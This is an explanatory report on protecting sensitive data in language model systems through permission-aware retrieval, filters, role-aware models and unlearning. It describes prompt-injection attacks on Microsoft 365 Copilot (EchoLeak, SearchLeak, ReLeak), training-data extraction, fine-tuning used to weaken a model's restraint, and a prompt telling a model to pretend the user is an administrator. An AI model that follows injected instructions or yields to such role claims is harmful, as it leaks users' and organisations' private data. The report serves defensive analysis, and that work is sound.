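# Access control, filtering and unlearning as ways to keep sensitive information out of language model outputs

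## Where does sensitive information sit in a language model system, and where can it be stopped?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of a word). Developers train it on very large collections of text, much of it from the web, and then build it into chatbots, office assistants and coding tools. Such a system may be able to reveal information that not every user should receive, such as a private person's phone number, a company's internal emails, or practical advice on working with a dangerous pathogen.

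Developers mostly try to keep sensitive information out of model outputs in three ways. Access control limits which data or abilities a user can reach, based on the user's identity or role. Filtering uses checks outside the model to block or redirect a request before the model answers it, or an answer before the user sees it. Unlearning changes the trained model so that it no longer shows a chosen piece of knowledge. Which of these can work depends on where the information is.

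### Weights and context

Information in an answer comes from the model's weights, its context, or both. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers, often billions of them, that a model learns in training. In training, the program predicts the next token of a text, compares its prediction with the actual token, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough text, the weights encode grammar, many facts, and some passages word for word.

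Researchers call this last effect memorisation. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) lists what makes it more likely or easier to detect: rare or unique sequences, text that occurs many times in the training data, larger models, and longer prompts. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation from extraction. Text is memorised if it is stored in the model's weights and extracted if someone gets the model to output it, so a model can memorise text that nobody manages to extract. Since researchers cannot read the weights directly, they usually infer memorisation from extraction. They usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because shorter matches may be coincidence. Some matches are far longer. Cooper and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download,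 run and change it, and got it to reproduce the whole first Harry Potter novel almost verbatim.

The context is all the text a model receives for one answer: the developer's instructions, the user's prompt, earlier turns of the conversation, and any documents the system has fetched. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means fetching documents relevant to a question and putting them in the context. This doesn't change the model's weights, but it can still cause a leak. For example, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) reports that in early 2026 a bug caused Microsoft's Copilot Chat to summarise emails labelled confidential.

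### Why a model has no row to delete

A database stores a customer's phone number in a specific row, which the operator can look up by its key and delete. Queries for that row then return nothing. Backups may also need cleaning, but the operator can list them.

Each training sentence changes a very large number of a model's weights by tiny amounts, and the next sentence changes many of the same ones, so there is no index showing which weights hold a given fact. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes the result as entanglement, meaning that individual facts share weights with other knowledge, so an attempt to change one fact can damage unrelated knowledge.

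Sensitive information is hard to remove even before training. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, gives the example of the fact that Biden is the US president (as he then was). It appears in news articles, books and casual messages, in many different wordings, and anyone who wants to remove it must first find them all. Other facts are not stated anywhere in the data but can be inferred from it. Gray and Smith (2025), in *Technologist Roundtable*, give the example of a dataset with two sentences, one stating that Lucy is going to John's house on Saturday and another that John's house is in Washington. Together they reveal that Lucy will be in Washington on Saturday, though neither does alone. This is latent information, as opposed to observed information, which a search of the training data can find.

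The claim that information is spread over the weights can be overstated, however. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched for single neurons, small units inside the network, that respond consistently to one well-known person or place. They picked a candidate neuron for each of 200 such entities in the model Qwen2.5-7B. For 131 of them, reversing the neuron's signal made the model lose facts about that entity while keeping its knowledge of others. In the reverse test, they replaced the name in a question with an X and switched on the matching neuron. On questions the model could already answer with the name present, a right answer appeared among its five most likely next tokens 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they switched on a different entity's neuron.

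The weights are therefore more ordered than "entangled" suggests. But the effect was weaker in the six other models, and the neuron looks more like a way to reach the facts than the place that stores them, since the researchers blocked it temporarily and erased nothing. The model may have other ways to reach the same facts. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) notes that models also keep knowledge in their token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token as it enters the network, and that most erasure methods leave these unchanged.

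The dependable way to remove a document's influence from the weights is to train a new model without it, but this is usually too expensive for a large model. As an alternative, Liu discusses keeping material that may need deleting out of the training data and in a separate store, from which the system retrieves it. The material is then trivial to delete, but it now passes through the context, where simple prompts may be enough to extract it.

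### The path of one request

Suppose an employee asks her company's AI assistant what the company paid for a supplier it bought last year. The system typically handles her question in the following steps, though their order varies between products.

1. Login. The employee signs in, and the system learns who is asking. Microsoft applies the same sign-in rules to its 365 Copilot assistant as to its other office services, including a second proof of identity where the customer requires one.
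2. Retrieval. The assistant searches the firm's emails, chats and files for passages about the purchase and adds them to her question. In Copilot this search covers only what the signed-in user has permission to open. If the contract is closed to her, the model never receives it.
3. Prompt filter. A classifier, which is a model trained to sort text into classes such as allowed and not allowed, inspects the request.
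4. Model. The model writes an answer, drawing on its context and its weights. Nothing in the resulting text reliably marks which of the two a given sentence came from.
5. Output filter. Another check inspects the answer. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes such a pair for the OpenAI models on its Azure cloud service, where classifiers examine both the prompt and the completion.
6. User. The employee reads the answer, and from here on no technical control applies to what she does with it.

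A filter's inputs matter as much as its quality. If an employee asks a harmless question and retrieval attaches a confidential contract to it, a prompt filter that reads only the question will miss the contract. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* reports that the classifiers on its Claude Fable models examine everything the model reads, including files, web search results and memory from earlier conversations. Flagged requests often go to a less capable model instead of being refused, which is known as fallback. The classifiers can also stop an answer midway, when the user may already have seen the beginning.

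According to Microsoft's *Privacy and protections*, Copilot Chat also stores the prompt and response for auditing before it returns the answer to the user. This creates another copy of any sensitive text in the exchange, but that copy is an ordinary record that someone can delete.

Access control acts at login and retrieval. It can also determine which model a person can use. Under trusted access, for example, vetted users get a version with fewer restrictions than the public one. Filters check the model's input and output. Unlearning changes the model before any request arrives, and its effect appears only when the model writes. Training-data filtering happens even earlier, by leaving chosen documents out of the training data.

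Each method therefore misses some leaks. Document permissions don't protect a phone number stored in the model's weights, since anyone who can use the model can ask for it. Even after unlearning has removed every trace of a purchase price from the weights, the model can still repeat the price from a contract in its context.

### Three kinds of sensitive information

The same system may have to protect information of very different sorts.

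| | Who may have it | Form | Damage from one leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | The person concerned, and others with a lawful reason | Mostly discrete records, though a model can infer some of it | Falls on one person or a few; can be grave for them, and is hard to undo |
| Confidential documents | People the organisation chooses | Discrete files and messages | From embarrassment to a lost deal or a lawsuit |
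| Hazardous knowledge | Vetted specialists, for some of it perhaps nobody | Diffuse, and mixed with ordinary science | Small for most single facts; possibly mass casualties for a working method |

Confidential documents are the easiest sensitive information to protect with access control. Each file has an owner and usually a list of permitted readers, and it normally enters the system through retrieval. Access control becomes harder to apply if the organisation trains a model on its documents, because the weights do not include the list of readers.

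A model can infer sensitive information about a person even after all of her records have been removed. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which a developer removes a person's records completely by retraining the model. A user then enters her address and some demographic details, and the model correctly guesses information about her health from what it learned about similar people.

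Hazardous knowledge may not come from any single record that a developer could remove. A developer can drop a particular paper on designing viruses from the training data, but a model can learn how to synthesise a toxic molecule from patterns across much of chemistry. Restricting such knowledge also affects legitimate work. Anthropic says its safeguards catch a large fraction of the biology questions it considers dual-use (useful for both benefit and harm), including questions about drug design, and it advises professional biologists against relying on Fable models for now. A company would be unlikely to accept that much disruption to protect its meeting notes, but it makes more sense where a single harmful answer could contribute to a biological weapon.

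### Four people to defend against

A safeguard that stops one person may not slow another at all.

An ordinary user may receive sensitive information without looking for it. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared everyday sentences with prompts that quote the opening of a real training document, using three models whose training data is public. The quoted openings produced far more training text, between 4 and 57 times as much on one measure of near-verbatim recall, which is mildly reassuring for ordinary use. More surprisingly, the models often reproduced as much training text with no prompt as with the quoted openings, though most of that text was duplicated licences, code and templates.

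The curious insider has a genuine account and wants to see what colleagues earn or what the board discussed. If the permissions on a salary spreadsheet are too broad, she can find out what colleagues earn by asking the assistant, which takes no technical skill.

The determined attacker can only send prompts, but sends many, rewording the request after each refusal, splitting a forbidden question into harmless-looking parts, or putting it in code. The attacker may not need an account if they use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or email that the model mistakenly follows when it reads the text for another user.

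Anyone who has a model's weights, whether the developer published them or a thief copied them, can run the model without filters or logins, because those are separate software. The only remaining protections are the changes the developer made to the weights and the information the developer left out of them, and the holder can undo these by training the model further. Some customers of closed models can also fine-tune them (train them further on chosen examples). Cooper recounts how Javi Rando, a co-author, used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to weaken the restraint trained into ChatGPT, and then extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles from it.

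### Removal, suppression and how to measure them

Whether the weights still contain the information matters a great deal to someone who holds the weights, but hardly at all to an ordinary user. Bogen and colleagues therefore distinguish removal, after which the information no longer influences the weights, from suppression, which leaves it in the weights but makes it unlikely to appear in outputs. A filter can only suppress information. Retraining without a document removes that document's influence on the weights. Unlearning aims at removal but may only achieve suppression.

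A model's failure to output information is poor evidence that the information is gone from its weights. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes a model that was taught a series of facts until it could no longer answer questions about some of the earlier ones. For facts taught by repeated statements, the model still kept about 69% of the original gain in the log-probability it gave to a sentence stating the fact. Removing information doesn't guarantee that a model won't output it, either. A model retrained without a certain phone number has still learned the format of phone numbers and may produce that one.

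Gray and Smith report that experts disagree about whether output filters count as "unlearning". Using the word only for changes to a trained model's weights distinguishes these changes from filters, which fail in different ways. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, add that unlearning must be selective, removing the target information while preserving the model's general ability.

The basic measures of a filter are its rates of false positives, which are harmless exchanges it blocks, and false negatives, which are sensitive exchanges it lets through. When sensitive exchanges are rare, even a filter with a low false positive rate can block mostly harmless ones. For example, if 100 of a million exchanges are sensitive, a filter that blocks 1% of the harmless ones and misses 5% of the sensitive ones will block 9,999 harmless exchanges and 95 sensitive ones, so about 99% of what it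 blocks is harmless.

Repeated attempts also make a filter less effective. If it misses 1% of an attacker's attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from refusals and operators close accounts, but the miss rate for single prompts still understates what a persistent attacker can get.

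Evaluating unlearning requires further measures. Researchers test it on a forget set, the data whose effect they want to remove, and a retain set, on which the model must still perform well. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) sets out four criteria: the model stops giving the unwanted answers, it still withholds them when the question is reworded, its answers on the retain set stay much the same, and the procedure takes fewer resources than retraining. Liu adds the speed of relearning, or how little further training brings the knowledge back. Loss of general ability shows up as lower scores on the retain set or on broad tests of knowledge and reasoning, and it can affect abilities far removed from the unlearned material. Experts at the roundtable that Gray and Smith summarised warned that unlearning bioweapons information might weaken a model's general science, and possibly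 even its essay writing.

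## How does access control over retrieved documents work, and why do leaks still happen?

Most organisations already have rules about who may open files such as the salary spreadsheet or the board minutes, and the file system enforces them. Permission-aware retrieval applies the same rules to an AI assistant's search, so the model receives only text that the user could have opened directly.

### From a file's permissions to the model's context

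The work starts before anyone asks a question.

1. Indexing. The system cuts each document into chunks, often a few paragraphs long, and computes a vector for each one. A vector here is a list of numbers that comes out similar for chunks on similar subjects. The vectors go into a search index.
2. Copying the permissions. Next to each vector, the system stores the access attributes of the source document, such as the users, groups or roles that may read it.
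3. Identifying the user. The employee's question reaches the search together with her identity, which comes from her login and not from anything she types. Writing "I am the finance director" in the prompt gains her nothing.
4. Searching and excluding. The system ranks chunks by how close their vectors are to the question's vector, and excludes those whose attributes don't match her identity.
5. Handing over. The remaining chunks go into the model's context.

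*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an insurance officer who is allowed to see claim 4471, because it is in her queue, but not claim 4472. If two claims have nearly identical wording, a similarity search would return both, and the system can distinguish them only by the attributes copied in step 2.

Designers can exclude documents a user isn't allowed to open either before or after ranking. Suppose a search fetches the ten best matches for an employee's question, but she isn't allowed to open seven of them. If the system filters after ranking, it passes only the other three to the model. If it filters first, it ranks only the documents she can open and passes ten, and the seven additional documents may include the one that answers her question.

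The system can make up for documents the user isn't allowed to open by fetching more. If the user has access to three documents in ten, fetching about 33 will leave ten, and this takes little compute. With access to one in a hundred, the system has to fetch about 1,000.

Filtering after retrieval is also riskier, because the forbidden text has already left the store and only one piece of code keeps it from the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* rates this design as the easiest to build but insufficient on its own. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on protecting RAG systems, cites an experiment in which this design exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. The rate can be this high even for a user who may read most of the chunks. If she may read 82% of them and the search fetches ten without regard to permissions,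 the chance that at least one is forbidden is 1 − 0.82¹⁰, or about 86%. Exposure here presumably means that forbidden text entered the pipeline, and a working filter would still remove it before the model writes its answer.

Filters don't always work, however. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) simulated the kind of bug programmers introduce when they write permission filters into an application, and data leaked in two of 1,000 queries. When the database enforced the rule on every row, nothing leaked. Liu and colleagues conclude from such results that database-level rules eliminate the problem, but the difference between two leaks and none is weak evidence, since zero leaks in 1,000 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. The better argument for database-level rules is that they apply to every query, including those where the programmer forgot the filter.

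Some information can leak even if the filter removes every forbidden document. Text search engines often score a match partly by how rare its words are across the whole collection, including hidden documents. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) describes earlier research in which such statistics revealed whether a chosen word occurred in documents that the user could not open. If the word is the code name of a merger, knowing that it appears may reveal most of the secret.

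Filtering first can miss good matches, because fast vector search is approximate. A common kind of index links each vector to its near neighbours and finds matches by moving from one to the next. If most vectors along the way are forbidden, the search may run out of permitted ones to follow. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) cites research showing that filters break the assumptions behind these indexes' accuracy.

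Building a separate index for each role avoids this but takes more storage, because a vector shared by *m* roles is stored *m* times. A staff handbook open to 40 roles, for example, needs 40 copies. In experiments by Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), reported in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, which also describes this storage problem, separate indexes were more efficient for users who may see only a small part of the data, and one shared index with filtering afterwards was more efficient for users who may see most of it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* combines the designs in its insurance example: the search filters by attributes, a second filter checks the results, and the most sensitive files are kept in a separate index.

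Databases need finer access rules than folders do. A sales assistant may be allowed to see a customer's order history but not the customer's bank details, even though both may be in the same record. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) therefore describes separate checks on the person or company the question is about, the business area the data comes from, and individual fields. These checks run outside the language model, before the query.

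### What the method guarantees

A model cannot repeat a document it never received, however many times an attacker rewords the prompt. A filter on the model's answers cannot give the same assurance, because it has to recognise the sensitive text in whatever form the model writes it.

Access is also easy to revoke without retraining the model. When an employee leaves a project, an administrator removes her from the project's group, and the assistant stops retrieving the project's files for her once the index has the new permissions.

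How soon permission changes reach the index depends on the system. *Beyond Similarity Search* measured a negligible mean gap of 3.54 milliseconds between a change to a record and the matching change to its vector. The gap grows under heavy load, however, and a system that copied permissions only once a night could leave a dismissed employee with access for most of a day. The updates can also be large, because every chunk carries its own copy of the access attributes. Closing a site that holds 10,000 documents of 50 chunks each would require 500,000 changes.

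Deletion can also be delayed, because some indexes mark a vector as deleted without removing it. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers partly reconstructed the text behind such vectors, with an overlap of 0.207 on a scale from 0 to 1. They note that the vectors stay recoverable until the operator rebuilds the index. Reconstructing the text requires access to the stored vectors, which an ordinary user of the assistant doesn't have.

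Access control over retrieved documents doesn't change the model's weights, so the model can still reveal what it learned in training. (Some researchers train models to respect users' roles, but that is a different method.) Revoking a permission also doesn't remove the copies people have already made. For example, a summary that an employee saved last month is a new file with its own permissions.

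Checking one user's identity may not be enough if several people read the answer. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* deals with an assistant that remembers earlier conversations and takes part in group chats. A remembered item may enter the assistant's context only if everyone present belongs to the audience that first shared it. Something Alice told the assistant in private therefore stays out of a group chat that includes Bob. If Alice and Bob discussed something with the assistant together, it may come up again when Bob is alone with the assistant. If the system cannot establish who is present, it admits only public items.

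### Why the model should not make the decision

The evidence is against giving the model the documents along with the access rules and asking it to comply. *ARBITER* (2025) used language models to enforce role-based rules on a synthetic collection of documents and reached 85% accuracy. Liu and colleagues note that a simple fixed filter did better, scoring 0.93 to 0.94 compared with 0.89 on F1, a measure that combines wrongly flagged and missed cases.

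Leaks can also happen when a model is able to apply an access rule correctly but does not recognise that it needs to. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tested agents, which choose what to look up as they work through a task. Given a checklist of what to verify, the agents found the relevant facts and applied the authorisation rule correctly in 97.2 to 100% of the tasks with restricted records. Without the checklist, they opened records prematurely because they did not recognise that reading them needed authorisation, so the contents were already in their context before any later check.

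*Privacy Conductor* (2026) concludes that a language model cannot be trusted to decide who should receive a document. It places a fixed gate between the assistant and the document store. The gate applies a policy that an accountable person wrote, and the wording of a prompt cannot change the outcome.

Such a gate works only as well as its labels. Liu and colleagues report that some retrieval defences remained vulnerable when researchers randomly corrupted 5 to 10% of the documents' labels. In real companies, the more common problem may be labels that are technically correct but give far too many people access.

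### Permissions that were too broad to begin with

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the best-documented case. It searches only what the signed-in user has permission to open. The most common kind of leak happens even when this rule works as designed, because the user already had permission to open the leaked material.

*A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) describes a comic sketch in which an employee asks Copilot for help with her first-quarter goals. Copilot draws on a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and tells her that her job ends in February. The sketch is invented, but Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity told John that the firm has seen many cases of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had access. Bargury has a commercial interest in the problem, since Zenity sells software for policing such agents.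 Microsoft has the opposite interest, but it also calls oversharing one of the most common risks when companies introduce Copilot.

Oversharing means more people can open a file than anyone intended. It builds up through sites shared with the whole company, public links, and groups whose membership nobody has reviewed in years. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy risks in RAG systems, adds that staff put personal or sensitive details into documents without realising the system will later index them.

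Brenda was always allowed to open the file, and Copilot didn't create that permission, so one could say that nothing has leaked. But without Copilot she would have had to know that the file existed, or spend hours looking through folders. Many companies could tolerate careless permissions only because their search tools were poor. Bargury argues that they relied on this friction to deter curious people, and that it doesn't stop an agent. That seems right, because a search by meaning across every file Brenda can open doesn't require her to know the file's name, or even to be looking for it.

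The remedy is to correct the permissions, and Microsoft publishes a deployment plan for this. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) recommends Restricted Content Discovery as a stopgap. This setting hides whole sites from Copilot, but employees who already had permission to open the files on those sites can still open them directly.

### A rule that stopped working

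A company may want to keep some text away from an assistant even when the user is allowed to read it. In Microsoft 365, it can do this with a data loss prevention (DLP) policy, a rule that blocks certain uses of labelled content. For example, an administrator can stop Copilot from processing any email or document labelled "Confidential".

Office365ITPros tested such a policy with a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny". When asked about the project, Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. This is how the policy should work, although the reply confirms that the email exists.

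That test took place after Microsoft had repaired a fault. On 21 January 2026, customers began reporting that Copilot Chat was summarising labelled emails despite the policy. Microsoft's advisory of 3 February attributed this to a code error that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February. Sent Items is an obvious place to look for confidential email, and Office365ITPros remarks that testing the policy there would seem easy.

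Microsoft said in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* that the error gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see. This is plausible, because the affected emails were ones that the users had written themselves. Document permissions still worked when the DLP policy failed, and the harm was probably much smaller than if the permissions had failed and the policy had worked. Still, customers had set Microsoft's software not to process these emails, and it processed them anyway for at least about three weeks. TechInformed found that public copies of the incident record don't disclose when the defect first appeared, how many organisations it affected or how many emails Copilot processed.

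### Acting on someone else's instructions

Prompt injection defeats access control without violating any permission. A language model receives its instructions and documents as one run of text and cannot reliably tell which parts it should follow. When an assistant follows instructions in a stranger's email, it searches with the permissions of the signed-in employee. Every check passes because she is allowed to open those files, even though the assistant is now acting on behalf of the stranger, who is not. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy.

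According to Willison (2025), such a system is dangerous when it has access to private data, reads text from untrusted sources, and can send data out. An office assistant that reads incoming email meets the first two conditions by design. Access control affects only the first. It can limit the assistant's access to private data but not remove it, since an office assistant with no such access would be of little use.

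Researchers have repeatedly shown that Microsoft's Copilot is vulnerable to such leaks. In June 2025 the security company Aim disclosed a flaw it called EchoLeak, which attackers could exploit without the victim opening or clicking on anything. The data at risk included internal memos, strategic documents and personal identifiers, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Aim had told Microsoft about the flaw in January. By the time of the disclosure, Microsoft had released a fix, and it found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

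A year later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described a second flaw, which an attacker could exploit if the victim clicked one link. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that the attack could reach whatever the signed-in user could, including emails, calendar entries and indexed files. Oversharing therefore makes prompt injection worse. If an employee can open thousands of files she never needed, an attacker who controls her assistant can get those too. Microsoft fixed SearchLeak and reported no evidence of malicious use. In August, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported that Microsoft had also patched CoSnitch, another flaw Varonis found.

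On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more attacks that needed no click, found by the EchoLeak team, which now works for Cato Networks. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Cato had told Microsoft about all three by 20 August. Microsoft patched them on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, so the last stayed open for at least 87 days after the report. Cato knows of no case in which the attacks were exploited.

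There is no publicly known victim of EchoLeak, SearchLeak or ReLeak. This is only partly reassuring, because SiliconANGLE reported that EchoLeak would have given users and administrators no visible sign of the theft. Victims would therefore have been unlikely to come forward, and outsiders have to rely on what Microsoft and the researchers could detect.

The patches closed particular routes. Cato concluded, Faisal reports, that Copilot could not reliably tell untrusted content from legitimate instructions, and that Microsoft's defences against prompt injection blocked none of the three attacks. Each ability Copilot has gained, such as writing files or running code, has also created a new way for data to leak. More attacks like these seem likely while the underlying weakness remains. Varonis recommends, among other measures, tightening access so that Copilot indexes less, which would limit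 what future attacks could reach.

### Facts that no single document states

Permission checks apply to individual documents, but a secret can sometimes be worked out from several documents that the user is allowed to read. Suppose a manager can read a budget that puts the total pay of a four-person team at £260,000, and job advertisements that give the salaries of three of the posts as £60,000, £65,000 and £70,000. By subtracting, she can learn that the fourth person earns £65,000, even though she is not allowed to read the file that states it.

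She may open every document in this example, so permission-aware retrieval would not exclude any of them. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that language models can bypass document-level permissions this way, by combining harmless fragments from different files. It concludes that checking the user's identity before retrieval is no longer enough. The newer defences it describes filter individual entities, such as a person's name, and check permissions again before the text enters the model's context.

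These defences would help in some cases. If a set of meeting notes mentions a colleague's illness in passing, the system can remove that passage and keep the rest. The defences help less in the salary example, because the manager needs the budget total for her job and the total reveals the salary. Filters that classify questions by subject also miss some cases. Liu and colleagues cite a business confidentiality filter whose recall, the share of confidential cases it caught, fell to 74.35% when users did not name the project they were asking about, and someone piecing a secret together may not know that name.

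People could always make such inferences by hand, but with an assistant the manager no longer has to know which four documents to combine. She may learn her colleague's salary by asking about next year's budget.

### Clean-up and delay

For an organisation with many years of files, most of the work in permission-aware retrieval is probably correcting the permissions. Software can list the sites that are open to the whole company, but it cannot determine whether anyone intended them to be. Someone has to find the owners and ask them, and some of them will have left. Administrators can also restrict too much. If they hide a whole site from Copilot because one folder on it is sensitive, the people who need the other folders get worse answers.

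In a survey of security leaders published in July 2026, two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Microsoft Copilot (Palmer, 2026, *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*). Of those, 73%, or about half of all organisations surveyed, said one reason was that AI could surface confidential internal information. Three-quarters of senior executives had ordered a delay, compared with 60% of managers.

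The survey comes from CoreView, which sells software for managing and securing Microsoft 365 and benefits if companies worry about their permissions. The "delayed or cancelled" category also counts a company that waited a month the same as one that gave up. The finding is more credible because Microsoft gives a similar warning about oversharing, despite its interest in selling Copilot. Companies have still adopted Copilot despite the delays, and Office365ITPros put the number of paid seats at 15 million in February 2026.

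## Can one model give different users different answers?

Permission-aware retrieval does not protect records that an organisation has used to train its model. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a clinic that trains a model on all its records and then offers it to doctors, nurses, technicians and administrative staff. The file system kept nurses from seeing the payroll, but anyone who can query the model may be able to extract it, because the model was trained on the payroll along with everything else.

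The clinic could train a full model for each group of staff, but that is expensive. Researchers have instead looked for ways to make one model answer according to who is asking. Developers of public models have a similar problem when they want to offer an ability, such as finding security flaws, to only some customers.

### Telling the model who is asking

The easiest method is to write the user's role and the access rules into the prompt. The system adds this text after login, so the user can't edit it, but the model processes it together with whatever the user writes.

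In *PERMIT*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on hospital documents by putting a whole record into the context and telling the model which fields the user was allowed to see, with four permission levels for each of four roles. Without any rules, the models disclosed restricted information in about 97% of answers. With the rules in the prompt, the rate fell to 9.0% for Llama 3.1 8B but only to 42.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen also became worse at giving users the information they were allowed to see, and its F1 score on those fields fell from 0.773 to 0.538. Attacks such as telling the model to pretend that the user had administrator privileges raised Llama's leakage to 14.0%.

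A very short cue in the prompt may not change a model's answers. Jayaraman and colleagues fine-tuned models on several sets of data, marking each question with a prefix such as "use domain 1", and found that changing the prefix made almost no difference to the answers. They attribute this to the models learning to ignore prefixes that differed by only one or two tokens, and accept that a different prompt might work better.

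### Adding a second check

Another option is to separate writing the answer from deciding whether to release it. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) compared this two-step design with a one-step design, using questions about databases from two public collections, Spider and BIRD. They gave each database four roles, ranging from full access to access to only a few harmless tables. The model had to write a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, if the user's role permitted it, and refuse otherwise. In the one-step design, a single model made the decision and wrote the query. In the two-step design, one model wrote the query without seeing the rules, and a second model checked the query against the rules and allowed or denied it.

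When the prompts contained no worked examples, the second step improved the F1 score for refusals in all four models on both collections. On BIRD, GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 0.701 to 0.852, and the much weaker Mistral 7B's rose from 0.552 to 0.816. Mistral's gain was partly due to GPT-4o-mini, a better model, doing the checking. When Mistral 7B was the checker on Spider, about half of its refusals were wrong. With worked examples in the prompt, the second step lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on BIRD from 0.780 to 0.720.

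Longer rules made every design less reliable. Klisura and colleagues grouped the BIRD policies by length, with group averages ranging from about 2,700 to about 22,700 characters. Between the shortest and longest groups, the F1 score fell from 0.81 to 0.63 for one-step prompting, from 0.90 to 0.69 for the two-step design, and from 0.77 to 0.55 for a model fine-tuned on the task. They also report that on the longest policies the three designs wrongly permitted 19%, 33% and 40% of queries. These last figures are doubtful, because the 33% for the two-step design is hard to reconcile with its recall of 0.974 in the same table, which would mean that it refused 97% of the forbidden queries.

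The policies in this experiment were lists of GRANT statements, the commands that set permissions in a database. The database software would have enforced them exactly, however long the lists were. Klisura and colleagues chose databases because a program can compute the correct decisions and score the models against them. The experiment therefore shows how well models follow access rules, but it does not justify using a model to control access to a database. The method is more relevant to free text, such as a summary of a patient's history, where no such program exists, but the checker's errors would also be harder to detect there.

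### Training the model to refuse by role

Fine-tuning can teach a model to take the user's role into account without a long list of rules in the prompt. The developer trains the model on many examples, each containing a role, a question and the right response, which is an answer for some roles and a refusal for others.

This works well on questions like those in the training examples. Klisura and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on Spider, and it scored 0.933 on new questions from Spider, the best result in their study. On BIRD, which has larger databases and longer policies, it scored 0.663. Llama 3.1 8B gained little on BIRD from the same training, scoring 0.646 compared with 0.633 for the untrained model with a plain prompt.

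Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, set a harder task. They invented organisations with 20 roles each, where managers inherit their staff's permissions, and trained six models on 6,000 examples. The models had to infer the rules without being given them in writing. On one set of test questions, the models answered 24 to 34% of the unauthorised requests and refused 17 to 23% of the valid ones.

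The same six models did better when the researchers trained them only to output "True" or "False" for access. They refused 5 to 12% of valid requests but still granted 20 to 31% of unauthorised ones. Deciding and answering at once seems to be harder than deciding alone, which is consistent with the gains from a second check. Error rates might be lower in a real company, because Almheiri and colleagues built this test by grouping a public collection of general instructions by similarity and assigning the groups to roles, which made some of the boundaries fairly arbitrary.

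Other researchers still leave the decision to the model but change the cue it learns to respond to. *sudoLLM*, by Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, alters each query slightly depending on the user and trains the model to give sensitive information only when it detects the authorised pattern. In *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026), information and users both carry permission labels, and the model works through the permission decision in its reasoning before it answers.

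A learned refusal can also fail after it has begun. Klisura and colleagues found that smaller models sometimes began with "Access Denied" and then wrote out all or part of the forbidden query.

### Steering the model's activations

As a model reads text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Changing these numbers while the model runs can change what it writes without altering its weights.

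Sun and colleagues gave models the same question and record under different permission rules and compared the activations. In Llama 3.1 8B each list has 4,096 numbers, but 17 directions in that space accounted for 80% of the differences between permissions. (Accounting for 95% took 220.) They therefore trained a small correction that acts only on a few such directions:

1. Take the activations *h* at a chosen layer and measure them along the permission directions, which gives a short list *z* = *Rh*.
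2. Adjust this list with numbers trained for the user's permission level *k*: *z′* = *W*ₖ*z* + *b*ₖ.
3. Add the change back to the activations: *h′* = *h* + α*R*ᵀ(*z′* − *z*).

The factor α sets the strength of the correction. A weak correction left noticeable leakage, while values of α much higher than 0.5 made the answers worse, probably because the correction also suppressed permitted information.

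The correction reduced leakage to 0.0% for Llama and 2.5% for Qwen, compared with 9.0% and 42.2% when the rules were only in the prompt. It did little harm to usefulness. Llama's F1 score on the permitted fields was 0.828, compared with 0.853 with no access control, and Qwen's rose from 0.773 to 0.804. Answers took about 4% longer on Llama and 14% longer on Qwen. Under the attack prompts, Llama leaked in 1.0% of cases.

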